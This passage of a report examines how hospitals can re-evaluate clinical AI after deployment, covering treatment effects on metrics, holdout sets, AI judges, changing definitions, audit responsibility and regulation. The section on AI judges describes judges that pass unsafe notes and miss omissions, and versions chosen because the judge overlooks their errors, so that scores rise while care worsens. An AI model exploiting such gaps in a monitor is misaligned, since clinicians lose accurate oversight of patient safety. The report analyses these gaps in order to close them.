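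Even the first live audit may not be comparable with a baseline recorded while the system ran silently. Once staff see the alerts, they treat patients differently, which changes later vital signs and laboratory results, and so the later alerts. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction in outcomes* (2020) makes this point about tests on past records, where no one saw the alerts. A hospital could record a second baseline in the first months of live use and compare later audits with that.

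### Recovering what would have happened without the alert

The easiest remedy is to check the predictions only in patients whom staff did not treat. These patients are mostly at low risk, so overall figures such as AUROC will be misleading. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* proposes comparing patients at similar risk, which reduces this problem. In a test on surgical records, this method raised an alarm during the pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea after operations, while a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated. The method has little data to use if staff treat nearly every high-risk patient.

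A more reliable remedy is to withhold the prediction from some patients at random. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues recommend this for updating risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would receive ordinary care without a score, and developers would use their outcomes to train the next version. The researchers argue that going without a holdout group can be less ethical, because an inaccurate update affects everyone, while a holdout limits the harm to one group. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows more slowly than the population, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm.

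That argument is much weaker for an alert that already prevents serious harm. In the septic shock example, withholding the alert leads to 0.4 preventable cases of shock for every potential case in the holdout group. To collect 180 potential cases, as many as in a quarterly audit, the hospital would have to let 72 preventable cases happen. The total would be the same whether the hospital withheld the alert from 10% of patients for 30 months or from half of them for six months. Withholding an alert is easier to defend before anyone knows whether it works, for example during a staggered rollout.

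Some hospitals may already have the data they need from a randomised trial of the treatment, although these data become outdated like any other reference set. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains that the trial's control group gives an unbiased test of the model, but simply adding the treated patients can lead the hospital to choose the worse of two models. The paper's method reweights the treated patients to resemble untreated patients, and in the experiments it picked the better model more consistently than using the control group alone did.

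Developers can also build a model that predicts a patient's risk under a stated treatment, so that the target stays the same when treatment changes. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that this usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and proposes a second model component to limit the loss. Balcarcel and colleagues add that without trial data, such models rely on strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

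Most hospitals can at least record whether staff saw each alert and what they did next. If staff acted on nearly every alert and fewer patients deteriorated, measured accuracy may have fallen because treatment prevented the deterioration that the system predicted. If staff ignored most alerts, treatment is unlikely to explain the fall.

### AI judges and the standards they apply

Clinicians can't read every note that a drafting system produces, so developers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing in November 2026, warn that high agreement between a judge and clinicians can hide dangerous errors. In their hypothetical example, a judge's grades differ from clinicians' on 10 of 100 notes, because it passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones. Agreement is 90% whether 50 of the notes are unsafe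 or only five, but the judge catches 90% of the unsafe notes in the first case and none in the second.

Real judges have done almost as badly. The same paper cites Gershon and colleagues' evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system, in which judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A hospital should therefore ask what share of unsafe outputs a judge catches. It should also ask specifically about omissions, because in another study the paper cites, eight judge designs were little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed.

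A judge's results also depend heavily on its instructions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial note-drafting products and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. They then had the same model review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes twice, with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

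Changing the instruction raised the share of notes with at least one confirmed error from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital that made this change between audits would think its product had become much worse. Using a different company's model with the strict instruction also raised the share, from 27.8% to 54.8%.

Fox and colleagues treat neither rate as the true one. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. The sample is tiny and includes only errors rated important, but it suggests the strict standard leaves out problems clinicians would want to fix.

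Replacing the judge with a newer model can cause the same problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised the judge's accuracy on one set from 46% to 62%, while switching between successive MiniMax releases made no significant difference. A majority vote among five runs of the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy by only two points, because the runs tended to make the same mistakes. The data were not clinical, but a hospital can't assume that a newer judge's scores will be comparable with the old ones.

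### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of human-graded cases, which the current judge grades again at regular intervals. Because the cases and the human grades stay the same, a sustained shift in the judge's scores must come from the judge.

| Judge's scores on the fixed cases | Judge's scores on new notes | Likely explanation |
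|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Lower | The drafting system or the mix of patients has changed |
| Lower | Lower | The judge has changed, and the system may have changed too |
| Lower | Unchanged | The judge has become stricter, and the notes may have improved |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of change, except in errors the judge overlooks |

Li tested the method on general chatbot answers and on summaries. On the chatbot answers, the method identified a new version of the judge in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the effects of a stricter prompt in 110 of 120. If both alarms go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, so a team still has to check the drafting system afterwards. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that fixed cases can't show whether the judge is reliable on current patients, and recommend that clinicians also review fresh cases.

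### Blinded comparison of two versions

The risks increase when developers use the judge to choose between versions, because they will tend to keep versions whose errors the judge overlooks. Scores can then rise while care gets worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge and by 13.1 when scored by another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

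One proposal is to test the new version directly against the one it would replace, on sealed cases. The assessors should have had no part in developing the judge or choosing the version, and should not know which system wrote which output or how the judge scored it. The team would set the acceptance criteria in advance and assess harms and subgroups separately.

This design also solves much of the problem of comparing results over time. Human graders can become stricter too, and they often disagree. In one study the paper cites, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. But if the same people grade both versions in the same week, a strict grader is strict with both, so the difference between the versions is still informative. Blinding may be imperfect if one version has a recognisable style.

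The drawback is that the old version must still be available and clinicians must read two outputs for every case. Abou Mrad and colleagues would match the effort to the risk. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release may be enough for a small change, while a risky change that is hard to reverse needs a test in live care. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their requirements are practical. Current practice is far from this standard. In a review they cite, 13 of the 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges had no human expert check the judge.

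### When the correct answer changes

An answer can become wrong when medicine changes. In 2016, international guidelines began defining sepsis by organ failure instead of signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically under the new one. A model can therefore fail a repeat test even if its output and its patients have not changed.

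A hospital can find out what happened by having doctors label the same patients under both definitions, then scoring both versions of the model against each set of labels. The figures here are invented.

| Sensitivity | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 68% |
| New version | 74% | 82% |

Under the definition that doctors now use, the old version scores 68% and the new version 82%, so the update gained 14 points. The decision to release it should be based on this comparison. A hospital that instead compared the old version's original 80% with the new version's 82% would conclude that the update had barely helped, because it would miss the 12 points that the old version lost when the definition changed. Rerunning the old version under the old definition is also a useful check. If it no longer scores about 80%, something else has changed, such as the mix of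 patients.

The six-point loss under the old definition also needs review. Some patients who meet only that definition may still need prompt treatment, so a doctor should check the ones the new version misses.

The same approach works for systems that give advice. Suppose a new guideline changes the right answer to 20 of 200 reference cases. A system that previously answered 180 correctly, including those 20, now scores 80% instead of 90% with the same answers. The hospital should report the 180 unaffected cases separately, because they are still comparable with the baseline, and use the other 20 to find outdated advice. If an AI judge grades the answers, its criteria also need to reflect the new guideline.

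Scoring under two standards takes more of the doctors' time and requires the original data. If a reference set stores only "sepsis" or "no sepsis" and nobody kept the laboratory results, doctors can't relabel the cases under a new definition.

### How quickly each approach uses up its evidence

Repeating a scheduled audit does little to weaken its evidence, because each audit usually tests an unchanged system on recent patients. But the gap between audits is long, and the grader, the treatment or the definition being used may change in that time. At each audit, reviewers could regrade a random sample of cases from the previous one without seeing the old grades. This would show the hospital whether grading has become stricter before it blames the software for worse results.

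Continuous monitoring also uses new patients, but it checks the results far more often. Li found that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new result, eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. A hospital therefore needs methods designed for repeated checks, such as a cumulative-sum chart. Monitoring that relies on recorded outcomes is also the approach most likely to flag a model as failing when treatment has in fact succeeded, since it may raise an alarm within weeks of staff starting to act on the model's alerts.

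The more often a maker updates its system, the faster it uses up sealed cases. A maker with 1,000 sealed cases could divide them into five batches of 200 and use a new batch for each release. The supply would last five years with yearly updates, 15 months with quarterly ones and five months with monthly ones. If the maker also used a batch for every failed attempt, it would run out sooner.

Plans agreed in advance can handle this better than the other approaches because the maker can state how many versions it expects to test and divide the permitted risk among them. The FDA's guidance already calls for test data that developers can't see, though AEGIS tested 11 versions on one fixed dataset. A plan should also require the maker to rescore the authorised version whenever the clinical standard changes. Otherwise, a limit such as "no more than 2 points below the authorised version" would compare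 sensitivities measured against two different standards.

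## Who repeats the evaluation and whether they have the means

Whoever repeats a safety evaluation needs access to the model and the patients' records, and the authority to stop the system if it fails. Usually no single party has all three. The maker, the hospital, a regulator or an outside body shared by many hospitals could do the work, and the choice limits how often the evaluation can realistically be repeated. For example, a hospital without staff to read charts can't run a quarterly audit.

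### What each party can see

The case for having the maker repeat the evaluation is that it can find a fault, repair it and send the repair to every customer. It has the code and the training data, it knows what each update changed, and it can spread the cost of one large test across hundreds of hospitals. But it may not hear that a laboratory has changed its methods, and it loses money if its product fails the test.

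A hospital knows which patients the alert missed, whether nurses responded and what else changed on the ward that month. It can switch the alert off the same day. But it lacks results from other hospitals to compare with its own, so when an alert's sensitivity falls, staff may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in their laboratory feed or in the product.

A regulator doesn't profit from a product's sales, and it can demand evidence from the maker and take the product off the market everywhere at once. However, the FDA doesn't hold hospitals' patient records. It has authority over devices and their makers, and it generally leaves the use of a device to hospitals and clinicians.

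A shared body can compare hospitals. If 19 of them report 80% sensitivity and one reports 70%, the fault is probably local. If sensitivity falls at all 20 in the same month, an update is a more likely cause. But the body depends on hospitals volunteering their data and confirming diagnoses in the same way. If doctors review charts at one hospital and rely on billing codes at another, the measured sensitivities may differ even when the alert works equally well at both.

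| | Model internals | Local patient records | Comparison across hospitals | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Yes | Only if hospitals share them | Yes, with shared data | Can withdraw or replace a version |
| Hospital | Rarely, unless it built the model | Yes | No | In its own wards and clinics |
| Regulator | Can ask the maker | No | Through makers' reports | Across the market |
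| Shared body | No | From members | Yes | None |

These roles overlap when a hospital builds its own model. The hospital can inspect and repair the model, but it has no outside maker to check its work. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

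### What American hospitals report doing

The best national figures come from an American Hospital Association (AHA) survey, which 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals answered between April and September 2024, a response rate of 51%. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems. Of those, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after implementation, and 58% had done so for all or most of them.

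Later papers have dropped the words "all or most". Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same survey and reported that 58.1% of hospitals conducted evaluation and monitoring after implementation. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cited this figure as the share of hospitals that did any monitoring, and added that most of these hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, although the survey had no question about it.

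Even the correct figures are weak evidence about safety. Respondents reported whether their hospital had evaluated "all", "most", "some", "few" or "none" of its models on its own data, or answered "don't know". A hospital that checked its sepsis alert once, a week after switching it on, could give the same answer as one that audits it every month. The models also included those for billing and scheduling. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, yet 18% of hospitals answered "don't know", which seems to leave only about 3% that answered "none".

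The results varied widely by type of hospital. The monitoring figures in this table cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. They appear to be based on the stricter measure, since they are consistent with the overall 58%.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Monitors all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 51% |
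| Urban | 81% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |

Independent hospitals have the lowest rate of monitoring, and the gap in testing between them and hospitals in larger systems may be growing. The share of independent hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. Among hospitals in larger systems, the share rose from 66% to 76%.

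Yet few independent hospitals use predictive AI. Applying these percentages to the number of hospitals that replied suggests that about five in six of the hospitals that did not report monitoring most of their models belonged to a multi-hospital system. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because many of these hospitals could share staff and data with others in their system.

The true rates may be lower than the survey suggests. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams weighted the results for such differences, but this can't correct for hospitals that did not reply because they had little to report. The answers are also more than two years old and don't cover systems that draft notes.

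Assigning responsibility for evaluation is a separate problem from having enough staff. In the survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same financial models. That works if each group has its own task, but if four committees can review a sepsis alert and none is required to, a warning may go unanswered.

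*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after it went live. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" at that point. The review does not establish this, because a paper about building and launching a system can easily leave out what happened next, and the 12 published studies may not represent hospitals in general.

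The review and the survey can both be right, because a hospital may have analysts who check a model's accuracy but no process for doctors to review its mistakes. That would be a serious gap for a system that drafts notes, since an analyst looking at error rates is unlikely to notice that a draft left out an allergy.

### Why incident reports are a poor trigger

Incident reports might seem a cheap alternative to testing for small hospitals. Staff would report harm as it happened, and a cluster of reports would prompt a re-evaluation. American law already requires both hospitals and makers to report deaths and serious injuries, and makers must also report malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

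But a gradual decline has no such event. When the invented hospital's alert goes from missing 12 septic patients a month to missing 18, each of the 18 looks like an ordinary missed case, and nobody can tell which six the alert would once have caught. A doctor who reviews one of these cases may reasonably blame a busy night or an unusual patient. People can see the extra harm only by counting all the cases, as an audit does.

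Boris Babic and colleagues found that the FDA had received 943 reports about 823 AI devices, little more than one per device. They argue that the reporting system suits these devices poorly because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, similarly note that the agency built its frameworks for static devices. Raw counts of reports also aren't rates, so reports about a product could double in a year because it became less safe or because twice as many hospitals bought it.

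Recalls also come late, since someone must find the fault first. The AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 of which had been involved in a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which seems a good reason to watch new products closely, but this figure probably exaggerates the early risk because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

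Reports are still useful for faults that a person can see, such as a draft that attributes a father's illness to his daughter. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, has extended its reporting network to AI. It asks for reports of any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, so staff can report a problem before it harms a patient. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them. The network accepts reports about AI tools in general, which could include note-drafting software that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

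### Official moves in the United States

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Law's (2025) *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that the agency particularly wanted strategies to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists "triggers for reassessment" among the topics. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and the request created no new duties.

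In its August 2026 paper on generative AI, the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Edwards (2026), in *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*, describes the paper as another request for feedback. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the FDA's approach to judging risk but asks for rules that are workable for the hospitals and clinics that use the devices.

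The most concrete step so far is an FDA contract with ECRI to monitor the performance of AI devices in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of American hospitals will advise the project, which will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. ECRI will then publish dashboards and independent evaluation reports. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, a full year of data will not be available before spring 2028.

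This is close to the shared body described above, with a regulator paying for it. It could show whether a product is failing everywhere or only at one hospital, which neither a maker nor a single hospital can easily establish alone. But the hospitals that volunteer are likely to be ones that already take monitoring seriously, and the project may have to choose among more than 1,600 authorised devices. Yesil points out that the project is building infrastructure, not enforcing rules. A poor result on a dashboard will protect patients only if a hospital, the maker or the FDA acts on it.

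The FDA also has a research partnership with the University of Maryland to develop tools for assessing the reliability of AI devices before and after deployment, according to the university's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

Accreditation could influence hospitals more directly. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment, monitor riskier tools more closely, and share reports of safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. If the Joint Commission made monitoring a condition of accreditation, inspectors could ask to see the baseline record and the latest audit, and hospitals without the staff to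 produce them would need help.

A proposed federal rule could leave hospitals with less information about the predictive models they use. The current rule, HTI-1, requires makers of certified electronic health record systems to disclose information about the predictive models they supply. ECRI notes that the proposed successor, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support. Hospitals that lost this information would have to obtain it through their contracts with vendors.

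### Duties in Britain and the European Union

British and European law is more explicit about who must monitor a device. In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require makers to have a surveillance plan for each device, collect data on its use and report serious incidents within 15 days. Hospitals have separate duties under the NHS safety standards, and imaging departments can use the Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance.

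The EU's medical device regulation also requires makers to collect and analyse data for as long as a device is in use. They must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. This comes closer than the American rules to requiring makers to report a gradual decline in performance. But a missed case of sepsis is counted only if somebody recognises that the alert contributed.

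When the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect, makers will have to monitor their systems after sale, and hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Hospitals that have reason to think a system presents a risk will have to stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities. Conteh and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where responsibility is spread among developers, vendors, hospitals and clinicians. European hospitals will still need staff to do the monitoring, and a small one will have as few septic patients to test with as a small American hospital.

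### Who should bear the burden

In its reply to the FDA's request, the AHA (2025) asked for risk-based standards after deployment that would concentrate oversight on the riskiest devices and apply to vendors and developers. It also asked the agency to fit new requirements into existing frameworks and address gaps in infrastructure. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the association was particularly concerned about rural and safety-net hospitals. The AHA has an interest in moving the cost to vendors, but its concern about small hospitals is consistent with the survey.

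Outside the hospital industry, the telehealth trade group ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability in its comments on generative AI, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. The objection is that surveillance is expensive for makers too. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that rules covering a product's whole life create barriers to entry and concentrate the market. If small makers leave, hospitals will have fewer products to choose from and less power to negotiate.

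Paragon Health Institute (2025), an American think tank, proposes to limit the burden by targeting devices when there are objective reasons to doubt their consistency. It recommends two kinds of surveillance. Periodic revalidation would repeat a device's validation without showing hospitals the maker's code or giving the maker access to patient data. Performance monitoring would use the device's output from real care, but only for devices whose unpredictability comes from their own programming.

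Paragon Health Institute's proposal would spare hospitals from monitoring simple, stable software and remove two common reasons for refusing to cooperate. It has two weaknesses as a safety policy. First, a predictable model can still become unsafe. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed all got worse even though they were unchanged, and the decline correlated with missing and late data. Under Paragon's proposal, such systems might get only the periodic test, which would miss the problem if it did not use the hospital's live data. Second, the proposal would keep the maker's acceptance criteria confidential, so a hospital couldn't tell whether a device that passed would meet the hospital's own 70% floor.

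Small hospitals may be unable to do local testing partly because they see too few cases. A critical access hospital with two septic patients a month would need seven and a half years to collect the 180 cases that the larger hypothetical hospital collects in a quarter, and hiring an analyst would not shorten that time. Twenty such hospitals pooling their cases would need four and a half months.

Pooling might be easier than it sounds, because small hospitals tend to get their models from the company that provides their record system. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of critical access hospitals that use predictive AI have models from that source. The company could run the pooled test if hospitals agreed to share outcomes, with an outside body checking the results. But if the company trains a separate version for each hospital, pooled results will not show whether any one version works.

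Even a very small hospital can confirm that laboratory results arrive on time, run a few reference cases after an update and practise working without the system, because these checks don't require many cases. They also have to happen locally, because an outside body is unlikely to notice a broken laboratory feed at one site. The work is therefore best divided so that hospitals check the data and how staff use the output, makers test each version, and a shared body compares outcomes across sites.

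Conteh and colleagues would go further and require every hospital to have an AI oversight committee, with targeted support for those that lack resources. A committee would at least give someone the job of responding to a warning. But without the support, a 20-bed hospital could comply by appointing a doctor who has no time to read charts.

### What a purchase contract must secure

A hospital with the staff to repeat an evaluation may still be unable to do it, because the maker controls the versions and the logs. The hospital should settle this before the purchase, when it can still choose another product. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI for digestive diseases, lists terms to negotiate, including access to data, version numbers, update policies, the ability to audit the system and responsibility after an adverse event.

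The notice period for an update has to be longer than the hospital's test. Two weeks may be enough to run a reference set, but a hospital that wants a two-month silent run needs access to the new version at least two months before the old one is withdrawn. The notice should also state what changed, including any change of language model, so that the hospital can choose the right test. Urgent security repairs need an exception from the notice period, with a check soon afterwards.

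**Version records.** Every output should be labeled with the version that produced it. If an update takes effect mid-quarter, the quarterly figure combines results from two versions. Without version records, the hospital can't separate the cases by version to find the cause of a drop in the figure. The record should include the threshold and, for a language model, the prompt version.

To repeat the evaluation, a hospital needs logs of the inputs as the model received them, when they arrived, each output, and what staff did with it. It should be able to export these logs without the maker's help. A hospital that audits yearly and takes a month to confirm diagnoses needs at least 13 months of logs, more than twice the AI Act's six-month minimum. The contract should also allow the hospital to share test results with other hospitals, because they can't pool their evaluations otherwise.

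The maker should keep the previous version ready to run until the hospital has accepted the new one, so that the hospital can switch back. The maker may be unable to promise this if the product depends on an outside company's language model. In that case, the contract can require the maker to pass on the company's retirement notices at once and to compare the old and new models while both still work.

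**Authority to suspend use.** The hospital should be able to switch the system off itself, at any hour, without paying a penalty or waiting for the maker to agree. It must also decide who may do so. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide this before they introduce a tool. The article separates three decisions: overriding one output, suspending the system across a unit and bringing it back into use. A nurse may need to override an output within seconds, but the decision to bring the system back should wait for someone who has seen the results of the repeat test.

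A large health system can probably insist on such terms. An independent hospital with 20 beds may have to accept the maker's standard contract, even though it has the fewest cases of its own and depends most on the maker's records. Small hospitals could negotiate as a group, or accreditors and regulators could publish standard clauses that makers would have to offer to every customer.
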